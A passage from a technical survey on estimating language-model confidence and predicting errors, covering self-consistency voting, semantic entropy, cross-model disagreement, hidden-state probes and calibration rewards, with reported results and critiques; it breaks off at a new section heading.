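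*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) tests newer models as question-answering agents in two conditions, one clean and one with the relevant evidence buried. In the clean condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more, with an average of 98.5, and 82.9% of them were right. With buried evidence, it got 26 of 123 answers wrong, and 22 of those errors had a confidence of at least 90. Only five answers had a confidence below 90. Four of them were wrong, so low confidence was a good sign of error, but it missed most of the failures. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely. It was close to calibrated in the clean condition and mildly overconfident with buried evidence.

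The gap between the two companies' models may partly depend on the test. Signal65, a commercial testing company, measured how often models invented answers to questions that could not be answered from the supplied documents. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol (10.3%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (7.6%) were fairly close, but the rate for Claude Fable 5.1 was only 0.7%. The benchmark records whether a model declines to answer, not how confident it is, so a model with a low rate could still be poorly calibrated on the questions it answers.

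## Agreement among repeated answers

### Voting over several attempts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used the variation among a model's sampled answers to raise accuracy. Their method, self-consistency, has three steps. A prompt with a few worked examples leads the model to write out its reasoning before its answer (chain-of-thought prompting). A program then draws k complete responses at random, instead of taking the most probable token at every step. Finally, it sets the reasoning aside, collects the k final answers and returns the most common one:

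chosen answer = arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here aᵢ is the final answer of response i, and 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 when that answer equals a and 0 otherwise.

One test problem describes a 60-mile bike trip with a stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end, and asks how far apart the stops are. Google's PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40 when it always took the most probable token. Two sampled responses reached the right answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. With 40 responses per problem, voting raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, only went from 4.1% to 7.3%. Five or ten responses usually gave most of the gain.

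Voting gets a question right when the right answer is the most common one, even if the model gives it less than half the time. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 40% of its attempts. If the other 60% are spread over many wrong answers, a vote among 40 responses will nearly always be right. But if 50% of the attempts give the same wrong answer, the vote will usually be wrong, and voting will be less accurate than a single response. This can happen when small models answer hard questions.

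Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the length-normalized probability of its response. This made almost no difference because the model gave nearly the same probability to all its solutions, right or wrong. PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1% with weighting and 74.4% without. So for answers with long reasoning, counting repeated answers provided information that the probability of a single response did not.

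### From votes to a confidence score

Self-consistency returns an answer, while the vote count behind it can serve a separate purpose as a self-monitoring signal. Wang and colleagues noticed that the share of responses matching the winning answer was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested using it as an estimate of uncertainty. If n₁ of the k answers match the most common one, then

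agreement = n₁ / k

Suppose ten samples split 7, 2 and 1 over three different answers. The agreement is 0.7. It ignores how the other three samples are distributed, which the entropy of the split takes into account:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ = −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 nats, and ten different ones have log 10, or about 2.30 nats.

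*Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) compares agreement with two other scores. The first is the lead of the most common answer over the runner-up. The second is 1 − H / log m, where H is the entropy of the answers and m is the number of different answers. A higher value means more confidence. The table applies these measures to four possible splits of the answers.

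| Ten answers split | Agreement | Lead over runner-up | Entropy H | 1 − H / log m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| 5, 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.50 | 0.16 |

Plain entropy rates an even split between two answers as more certain than the 7, 2, 1 split, which is odd when the goal is to predict whether the leading answer is right. The lead and the rescaled entropy both rate the 7, 2, 1 split as more certain.

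All these scores depend on the temperature. In the earlier example of three candidates at 70, 20 and 10%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the expected agreement from about 0.7 to 0.9. At a temperature of zero, agreement is always 1. Lyu and colleagues sampled at 0.4, and other studies have used temperatures from 0.5 to 1.0, so an agreement of 0.8 can mean different things in different studies.

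Lyu and colleagues tested the three scores on eleven models and nine datasets, including mathematics problems, questions that combine several facts, planning and family relationships. They drew 40 samples per question and averaged the results over five prompt styles. The table compares the Brier scores (lower is better) for agreement with those of the best alternative they ran on the same model.

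| Model | Agreement | Best alternative | Which alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.154 | Stated confidence |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.221 | 0.271 | Stated confidence |
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.179 | P(True) with eight examples |
| LLaMA, 70 billion | 0.154 | 0.252 | Token probability |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 0.204 | 0.389 | Token probability |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 0.232 | 0.474 | Token probability |

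Agreement beat token probability by wide margins in the LLaMA models, but token probability was a very weak baseline and the only alternative tested on them. In the 7-billion-parameter model, agreement was only slightly better than a constant confidence of 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The comparison with stated confidence in GPT-4 is fairer. Instruction tuning also harmed this signal, raising the Brier score for agreement from 0.202 to 0.239 in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. A further stage of training on human preferences raised it to 0.268. Of the three scores, agreement did best for most of the open models, while the other two did slightly better in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

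### Answers in free text

Counting votes requires a rule for when two answers are the same. With numbers or lettered options the rule is simple, but "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are different strings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar's *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty over meanings instead of strings. A program first samples several answers. It then puts two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, a judgement that it usually leaves to a separate model trained for that purpose. Entailment in one direction is not enough, since "Sydney" implies "a city in New South Wales" but not the reverse. Finally, it adds up the probabilities of the answers s in each cluster c and computes the entropy over clusters:

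p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over the answers s in c

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c | x) × log p(c | x), summed over the clusters c

If the model's probabilities are unavailable, one can estimate semantic entropy from the share of samples in each cluster. Suppose ten replies about Australia's capital contain seven different strings. Four name Canberra and appear 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, two name Sydney and appear once each, and "Melbourne" appears once. The entropy over strings is 1.83 nats. Clustering by meaning splits the replies 7, 2 and 1 and gives a semantic entropy of 0.80 nats, so more than half of the original entropy came from differences in wording.

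Longer texts raise a further difficulty, because a biography can be right about a person's profession and wrong about her birthplace. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), scores a text sentence by sentence. It takes one main response, samples several others to the same prompt, and checks how far the others support each sentence of the first. No database or search engine is necessary. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) describes three ways of making the comparison: measuring the similarity of sentences with a language model (BERTScore), asking questions about the main response and comparing the answers that the samples give, and counting how often the same short sequences of words occur. A later version simply asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence. With a score of 0 for yes and 1 for no, the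 average over N samples is the sentence's score:

inconsistency of sentence i = (1 / N) × Σₙ xᵢₙ

If the main response gives a birthplace and eight of ten samples fail to support it, the sentence scores 0.8 and is probably invented.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales tested this on 238 passages written by GPT-3, mostly about individual people, and compared the scores with labels of each sentence's factual accuracy. SelfCheckGPT did better than all their baselines, including ones that used token probabilities. The version that prompts a language model was clearly the best, but it also needed the most computation because it makes a separate request to compare each sentence with each sample. Biographies suit the method well because there are so many possible birthplaces and dates that a model is unlikely to make up the same one twice.

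### The assumption behind agreement

All of these methods assume that a model's answers vary more when it is uncertain. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, should reach the same answer more often than incorrect ones. This is plausible when a question has one right answer and many wrong ones, and when wrong attempts fail in different ways. It is less plausible when a question has only a few possible answers. It fails when the model is strongly biased toward one wrong answer, because every sample shares that bias and agreement among them is not independent evidence that the answer is right.

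Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied this failure directly. They took a model's answer at temperature zero and drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning as it, and an inconsistent error otherwise. This definition is strict, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time has a 46% chance of repeating it in all 15 samples, and one that gives it 80% of the time has only about a 4% chance. Many errors in the inconsistent group must therefore also have had high agreement.

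Their main experiment used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ (school science). For each combination of model and dataset, they built two tests with the same right answers and the same number of errors, but the errors were all self-consistent in one test and all inconsistent in the other. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the eight combinations.

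| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, with a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on SciQ, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.882 to 0.461. A large fall was inevitable because semantic entropy measures variation, and the researchers selected errors that had none. If every such error has an entropy of zero, it ties with the unanimous right answers and looks more certain than the right answers that varied, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5. The results for token probability and P(True) are more informative because the definition of these errors doesn't force either measure to fail. Both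 did worse on every combination, and token probability was often close to guessing. P(True) held up somewhat better, which suggests that a model can repeat an answer every time and still give it a lower probability of being true when asked.

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Checking for agreement therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make. This does not make unanimous answers from larger models less reliable, since the number of unanimous correct answers presumably grows too.

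Their remedy is to consult a second model. When Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters made self-consistent errors, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of those questions. So they had a second model read the question and the answer, trained a probe on its activations, and mixed the two probes' error scores:

score = (1 − λ) × score from the first model + λ × score from the second

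They chose λ on separate validation questions. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on SciQ, the first probe alone had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.845, and adding the 70-billion-parameter Llama instead raised it to 0.879. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen as the second model, the best λ was 1, so the smaller model's activations contributed nothing. Much of the gain therefore comes from having a more capable model check the answer, which no longer tests whether a model can predict its own failures.

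Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared only the models' texts, without using activations. They measured how similar a model's answers are to one another and to the answers of other models of about the same size. The gap between these two similarities is large when a model's answers closely resemble one another but differ from those of the other models. Adding this gap to the ordinary disagreement among the model's own samples improved the ranking of right and wrong answers over ten tasks with long answers, for five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The gap helped most with confident errors, where the model's own answers varied little. Because the models were of similar size, the improvement is less likely to be due to one model knowing more than the others.

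### An audit of 265,000 samples

Ding (2026) tested agreement as a confidence score on 265,000 samples in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, published in July 2026. Fifty-three students in a graduate computer science course each drew 50 samples per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family at a temperature of 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The data has 5,300 entries, each containing one student's 50 samples for one question with one model and prompt.

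The rank correlation between agreement and whether the most common answer was right lay between 0.20 and 0.59, depending on the model, the prompt and the test. It was positive in all twelve comparisons. Ding calls this weak, but the figures need some translation. When one of the two quantities is only right or wrong, a rank correlation can't reach 1. With a share p of right answers and no ties in agreement, its relation to the AUROC is

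AUROC = 0.5 + ρ / (2 × √(3p(1 − p)))

The lowest correlation, 0.20 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62, and the highest, 0.59 for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on AIME, to about 0.87. Ties lower both slightly. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed Ding's data and put the range at 0.61 to 0.85. Agreement was therefore of little use in the worst case, but in the best case it did as well as the better signals in the survey by Yona and colleagues.

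The worst results came from the largest model. The table shows the figures for GPQA.

| Model | Average agreement | Wrong overall | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first | 0.79 | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 was wrong on 52% of all its GPQA entries and on 48% of those in which at least 80% of its samples agreed. A user who accepted only the high-agreement answers would therefore have discarded nearly a quarter of the entries for little reduction in the error rate. When GPT-4.1 mini was prompted to reason first, the same rule lowered its error rate from 42% to 28%. Ding also simulated a system that passes low-agreement questions from a cheap model to a more expensive one. Its best accuracy was 36%, compared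 with 40% from using GPT-4.1 mini for every question.

Ding's comparison with other signals is too small to support firm conclusions. On 50 GPQA questions put to GPT-4.1 mini, the rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), all with very wide margins of error. Meyer and colleagues had found that stated confidence did better than agreement in newer models, but they used only three extra samples per question and tested the models on trivia, which they rarely got wrong.

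The audit has serious gaps, because the students wrote their own prompts and nobody recorded which version of each model they used or when. Ding therefore repeated part of the comparison in May 2026 with fixed versions from April 2025, one prompt, 48 questions and 20 samples each. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than GPT-4.1 mini (0.89 against 0.82), and both were 48% accurate. GPT-4.1's rank correlation was again lower (0.35 against 0.41), but a difference that small on 48 questions could easily be chance. It is therefore fairly secure that the larger model's answers agreed more without being correct more often, but the finding that its agreement was a worse guide to correctness still depends mainly on the original data.

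Ding calls GPT-4.1 a frontier model, which it no longer is. The audit also left out OpenAI's reasoning models, whose repeated errors may follow a different pattern. A smaller check used three models from Anthropic, with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average agreement of 0.94 and was wrong on 36% of its high-agreement answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers, and its rank correlation was 0.74, higher than that of any GPT-4.1 model. Ding takes this as a sign that the most consistent model is again not the most accurate, but accuracy was 58% for Opus and 63% for Sonnet, a difference of two questions. The Sonnet result seems more interesting, because it shows that agreement can work well on the same test where it nearly failed for GPT-4.1.

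### Where wrong agreement comes from

Most of a model's samples can agree on a wrong answer for several reasons. Chance alone will produce some agreement, especially with only four options. The model may favour an option because of its position in the list. It may have learned something false, perhaps from material that other models have also learned from. The answer may also be correct but marked wrong because of an error in the answer key.

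Zhang and colleagues measured the part due to chance. They took each set of samples whose most common answer was wrong and compared its agreement with that of simulated sets in which every sample is an independent draw. In their first simulation, the samples are right as often as the model is on that question, and the wrong ones fall evenly over the wrong answers. In the second, the wrong samples favour particular wrong answers, in proportions that the researchers estimated from other sets for the same question, so that no set helps to predict itself. The quantity of interest is the share of the real agreement that a simulation reproduces:

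coverage = average agreement in simulated sets with a wrong majority / average agreement in real ones

For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, their figures imply an average agreement of about 0.87 in the real answer sets where the majority was wrong. The simulation with evenly spread errors gives about 0.38, and the simulation with preferred wrong answers gives about 0.79. Chance on hard questions therefore explains less than half of the agreement, while a preference for one wrong answer explains nearly all of it. Across the three GPT-4.1 models, the simulation with preferred wrong answers reproduced 81 to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59 to 78% on AIME.

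The rest of the agreement on AIME may well come from the students' different prompts. If different prompts lead a model to different wrong answers, averaging over prompts will understate the agreement within each set. When Zhang and colleagues let the preferences vary from set to set, the simulated agreement on AIME was higher than the real agreement. In a second experiment, they used a single protocol for five open models with 9 to 122 billion parameters, and the fixed preferences reproduced all of the agreement on both tests. The wrong majorities in these models look like the result of independent draws from a lopsided distribution. We can't tell from these data whether GPT-4.1 is really different, because its samples came from another protocol.

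A slightly different prompt can change a model's most common answer, even when nearly all the samples from one prompt agree. With GPT-4.1 mini on GPQA, the most common answer differed on 40% of the questions between two sets of sampled answers collected under nominally the same conditions. Where at least 98% of the samples agreed, it still differed in 17% of cases.

A preference for one wrong answer can have several causes, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim to separate them. Ding tested one possible cause, option position, directly. He took 48 GPQA questions and drew 50 samples for each in the original order and in two random orders, tracking where the right answer moved. A model that chooses by content should change its letter when the options move. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models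 chose option D about 15% of the time instead of 25%, whatever its content. Reordering the options lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, close to the guessing level. Such a large drop is surprising, and the intervals around the two figures overlap, so the experiment needs repeating on a larger set. It still suggests a simple precaution, shuffling the options afresh for every sample, so that a preference for a position shows up as disagreement instead of false confidence.

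The position of the answer options can't explain all of the agreement on wrong answers, however. AIME problems have no options, yet evenly spread errors would produce only 34 to 44% of the agreement observed on wrong answers.

If several models shared a misconception, models from different providers would make the same errors. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with the three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. The table shows how many questions both models in each pair got wrong, and on how many of those they chose the same wrong option. The last column gives the share of matches expected if their choices were unrelated, given how often each model picks each letter when it is wrong.

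| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Share | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The excess is too large to plausibly be chance for Haiku and Sonnet (p = 0.003 and 0.005), but uncertain for Opus (p = 0.07). Agreement on these shared errors was high in both families. Flawed questions may explain part of the overlap. All four models got six of the 46 questions wrong, and on one of those they all chose D where the answer key lists B. Ding accepts that some GPQA items look ambiguous or mislabelled, and if the key is wrong, models that agree on the correct answer are counted as sharing an error. Still, in a much larger study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, two models gave the same answer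 in 60% of the cases where both were wrong.

These overlaps are much higher than the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found, but the figures measure different things. The 9.6% is a share of all the first model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the second model got right, while Ding and Kim count only questions both models got wrong. Wrong answers are also less likely to match by chance in free text than when there are only three wrong options. A second model will therefore often expose a repeated error, particularly when it can answer the question correctly, but agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

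Suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they agree on the right answer for 49% of the questions and on a wrong one for 3%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If instead both are wrong on 20% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on 70% of those, they agree on the right answer for 60% of the questions and on a wrong one for 14%, so when they agree, they are right only 81% of the time.

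### The cost of asking again

Measuring agreement takes more computation than using token probabilities, because k samples require about k times as much as one answer. A system can generate the samples in parallel, which keeps the delay close to that of the slowest response but does not reduce the total computation. The samples also give only a rough estimate of agreement. If a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, the measured share of that answer has a standard error of 0.14 with ten samples and 0.07 with forty.

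A few samples may be enough in practice. In a test by Lyu and colleagues with GPT-3.5 Turbo, three to five samples gave much more reliable confidence than one, and the Brier score usually stopped improving after 15 to 20. Sampling can also stop early when the first few answers agree. Ding simulated such a rule on the 50-sample sets and found that it needed 19.8 samples on average, with the same error rate for the majority answer. For GPT-4.1 mini with a prompt to reason first, it used 82% fewer samples. The rule stops soonest on unanimous answers, including self-consistent errors, for which the remaining samples would only have repeated the mistake. Checking the answer with a probe on a second model, as Tan and colleagues did, takes one pass through that model. They estimate that methods that sample from both models need 10 to 20 extra responses per question.

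## Training a model to predict its errors, and reading them from its internal states

### How a probe is built

Sampling several answers takes a lot of compute, and it misses errors that a model repeats every time. A probe needs only one answer and reads the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token and passes to the next layer.

To build a probe, one first has the model answer several thousand questions with known answers. A program saves one hidden state per question, often the one at the last token of the answer, and labels each answer right or wrong. It then fits a predictor to these pairs. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

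P(right) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Fitting means choosing the weights w and the constant b so that right answers get high probabilities and wrong answers get low ones. Finally, one tests the probe on questions not used in the fitting.

A linear probe on a hidden state of 2,048 numbers can normally classify up to 2,049 training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so good results on the training examples mean very little. New examples can also be too easy if the model attempts the same tasks repeatedly, because the probe could identify a task and base its prediction on how often attempts at it failed in the training data. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore keeps all attempts at one task together, in either the training data or the test data. It also penalizes large weights and compares the probe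 with a predictor that uses only how long the attempt has been running.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that the length of the reasoning, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem all predict whether the answer is right. A probe that detects only these can therefore score well, which is why the comparison with length matters. The study's probe was well calibrated on new problems, but it gave wrong answers a probability of at least 0.5 of being right more often when the failure came from a gap in the model's capability than when it was a near miss.

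### Gnosis

Most probes read a single hidden state. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) describes Gnosis, a predictor that reads the whole response. One input is the final layer's hidden state at every token of the question and answer. The other is the model's attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes a table of how much weight every token gives to every other. For a text of 12,000 tokens, one table has 144 million entries.

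Gnosis therefore first compresses both inputs to a fixed size. It pools the hidden states into 192 positions and shrinks each attention table to a 256-by-256 grid, using only one layer in five. A small network then searches the hidden states for patterns among neighbouring positions and condenses them into a short vector. A second network processes each attention grid as an image and combines the resulting features with simple statistics, such as how widely the attention spreads and how much of it stays on nearby tokens. It then mixes this information across heads and layers to produce another short vector. A final part joins the two vectors and outputs a probability that the answer is right. Gnosis adds about 5 million parameters and leaves the language model unchanged.

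Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a separate copy of Gnosis for each model. Each model answered about 14,000 competition mathematics problems twice and 40,000 trivia questions once, and a program labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference answer. For the largest model, gpt-oss-20B, generating the data and training took about 12 hours on two GPUs and cost about $25.

The table gives the AUROC on 18,000 new trivia questions. The Skywork reward model is an 8-billion-parameter language model trained to score replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro received each question with its answer and rated the answer's correctness.

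| Signal | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B Thinking | Qwen3 4B Instruct | gpt-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Skywork reward model | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Gnosis | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

On competition mathematics, Gnosis reached 0.93 to 0.96 for the three Qwen models and 0.85 for gpt-oss-20B. On MMLU-Pro, which was not in its training data, it reached 0.74 to 0.82. Gemini, one of the large external judges, did better than Gnosis on the trivia answers of Qwen3 1.7B and on gpt-oss-20B's answers to the mathematics problems (0.92 against 0.85) and to MMLU-Pro (0.78 against 0.75). Ghasemabadi and Niu therefore overstate the result when they write that Gnosis consistently outperforms these judges. Some of the baseline figures also need checking. On mathematics, one of the simpler methods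 has the same values on all five measures for Qwen3 4B Instruct and gpt-oss-20B, which looks like a copying error.

The judges were also at a disadvantage, because Gnosis had trained on tens of thousands of labelled answers from the model it was judging. Another trained probe is a fairer comparison. On Qwen3 1.7B, a probe that reads only the hidden state at the final answer token had an AUROC of 0.86 on mathematics, 0.71 on trivia and 0.69 on MMLU-Pro, while Gnosis had 0.95, 0.87 and 0.80. The whole response therefore seems to contain much information that its last token lacks. On trivia, adding attention to the hidden states did not raise the AUROC. On mathematics, hidden states and attention each gave 0.92 alone and 0.95 together.

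Response length could account for some of this success, particularly in mathematics. Ghasemabadi and Niu did not compare Gnosis with a predictor based on length alone, and compressing the input to a fixed size may not remove all traces of its original length. They also left out responses without a valid final answer. For Qwen3 8B, which they tested separately, these made up 36% of the responses to the mathematics problems.

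Gnosis accepts text of any length, so it can also judge an unfinished answer. Although it was trained only on complete responses, it came close to its best performance on mathematics and trivia after 40% of the response. On the mathematics problems, it had by then matched what the Skywork reward model and the single-token probe achieved with the full solution. Ghasemabadi and Niu propose stopping a response that is likely to fail, or handing the question to a stronger model. Each judgement would take only about 25 milliseconds. In practice, however, nobody knows when a response is 40% complete until it has finished. A practical system would need a rule based on the number of tokens so far, and such a rule might work differently for short and long responses.

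### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of attaching a separate predictor, developers can train the model to state better confidence figures. This requires a reward that is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence q. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

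Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p, so the expected score is lowest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right. If that chance is 0.6, a stated confidence of 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24, while a claim of certainty gives 0.40. Statisticians call a rule that gives the best expected score for stating the true probability a proper scoring rule. Saadat and Nemzer's points system, which rewarded claims of certainty, was not a proper scoring rule.

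The Brier score would still be a poor reward by itself. The second term, p(1 − p), is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong, so a model could get a perfect score by writing nonsense and giving it zero confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a reward for being right. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = c − (q − c)²

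If the model states its confidence honestly, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with the chance of being right, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer. Damani and colleagues prove that this works for any bounded proper scoring rule if the reward for being right is large enough, but not for the logarithmic score, which is unbounded. Under a logarithmic version of the same reward, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − log 2, or about −0.19, on average, which is less than the 0 earned by a deliberate error with zero confidence.

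They trained Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Two thirds of the questions were missing one or both of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence figure. They trained a second copy with the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table compares the two, with averages over six other datasets in the last two columns.

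| Training reward and signal | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reward, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Usual reward, answer probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Usual reward, linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Usual reward, separate 7B classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Brier reward, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

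The Brier reward hardly affected accuracy, which was 62.1% on HotpotQA compared with 63.0% under the usual reward, and 56.2% compared with 53.9% on the other tests. Under the usual reward, the ECE matched the error rate on both HotpotQA and the other tests, as it would if the model always claimed near-certainty. The Brier reward largely fixed this miscalibration on HotpotQA, but the ECE on the other tests was still high, at 0.21. On HotpotQA, answer probability from the model trained with the usual reward also ranked that model's answers slightly better than the Brier-trained model's confidence ranked its own. The Brier reward had an advantage in discrimination only on the other tests, where its AUROC stayed at 0.68.

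Damani and colleagues checked whether the written analysis of uncertainty explained the improvement. Asking the ordinary model for such an analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier reward still had an ECE of 0.09 when it skipped the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward. When trained on mathematics instead, the model matched the separate classifier in ECE, but its AUROC was only 0.67, compared with the classifier's 0.78. A preliminary round of imitation training raised the AUROC to 0.78 but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. All of these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

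### Self-calibration without labels

The Brier reward and the probes require questions with known answers. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this requirement in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*. Their method, SECL, uses P(True) to correct the model's stated confidence, so it depends on P(True) being more reliable than that stated confidence.

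Models tend to affirm any answer that a prompt presents to them, so SECL also computes P(True) for several alternative answers d and uses only the relative value:

normalized P(True) = exp(P(a) / τ) / [ exp(P(a) / τ) + Σ exp(P(d) / τ) ]

Here P(a) is the raw P(True) of the model's own answer, and τ is a temperature chosen for each model. If the stated confidence clearly differs from the normalized P(True), SECL trains the model to move its stated confidence part of the way towards that value. The correction is only partial because P(True) can be wrong on individual questions. SECL limits the difference to 15 percentage points and then takes half of it, so if the model states 90% and the normalized P(True) is 30%, the new target is 82.5%. Training changes only a set of added weights, about 0.01 to 0.02% of the model's size, and the changes accumulate over many questions. To save computation,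 SECL trains only in bursts of 50 questions, which begin when a shift in the entropy of the model's output suggests a new kind of question.

Hedna and colleagues tested SECL on a stream of 2,000 questions, 500 each from GSM8K, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC of normalized P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.548 | 0.650 |
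| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini, 3.8B | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.521 | 0.675 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.643 | 0.718 |

ECE fell by 56 to 78%, but the stated confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in three of the four models. SECL mainly corrected the overall level of confidence and lost much of the ranking information in the signal it learned from. The Brier scores after training, 0.254 for Gemma and 0.251 for Phi, also suggest that the gain in usefulness was small, since a constant confidence of 50% would score 0.25. Using the normalized P(True) directly would be better for finding errors, although it takes more computation per question.

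The results depend heavily on the teaching signal. When Hedna and colleagues replaced P(True) with agreement among ten samples for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, its ECE rose to 0.432, compared with 0.170 without any training. Agreement is high for repeated errors as well as for right answers, so the model learned to be confident in both. P(True) can also be a poor signal. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, normalized P(True) was less well calibrated than stated confidence at every temperature tested, and SECL brought no improvement. The four models in the table were chosen because P(True) worked better in them. SECL needs no labels while it runs, but checking whether it suits a given model requires labelled questions.

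### What ten trained models learned

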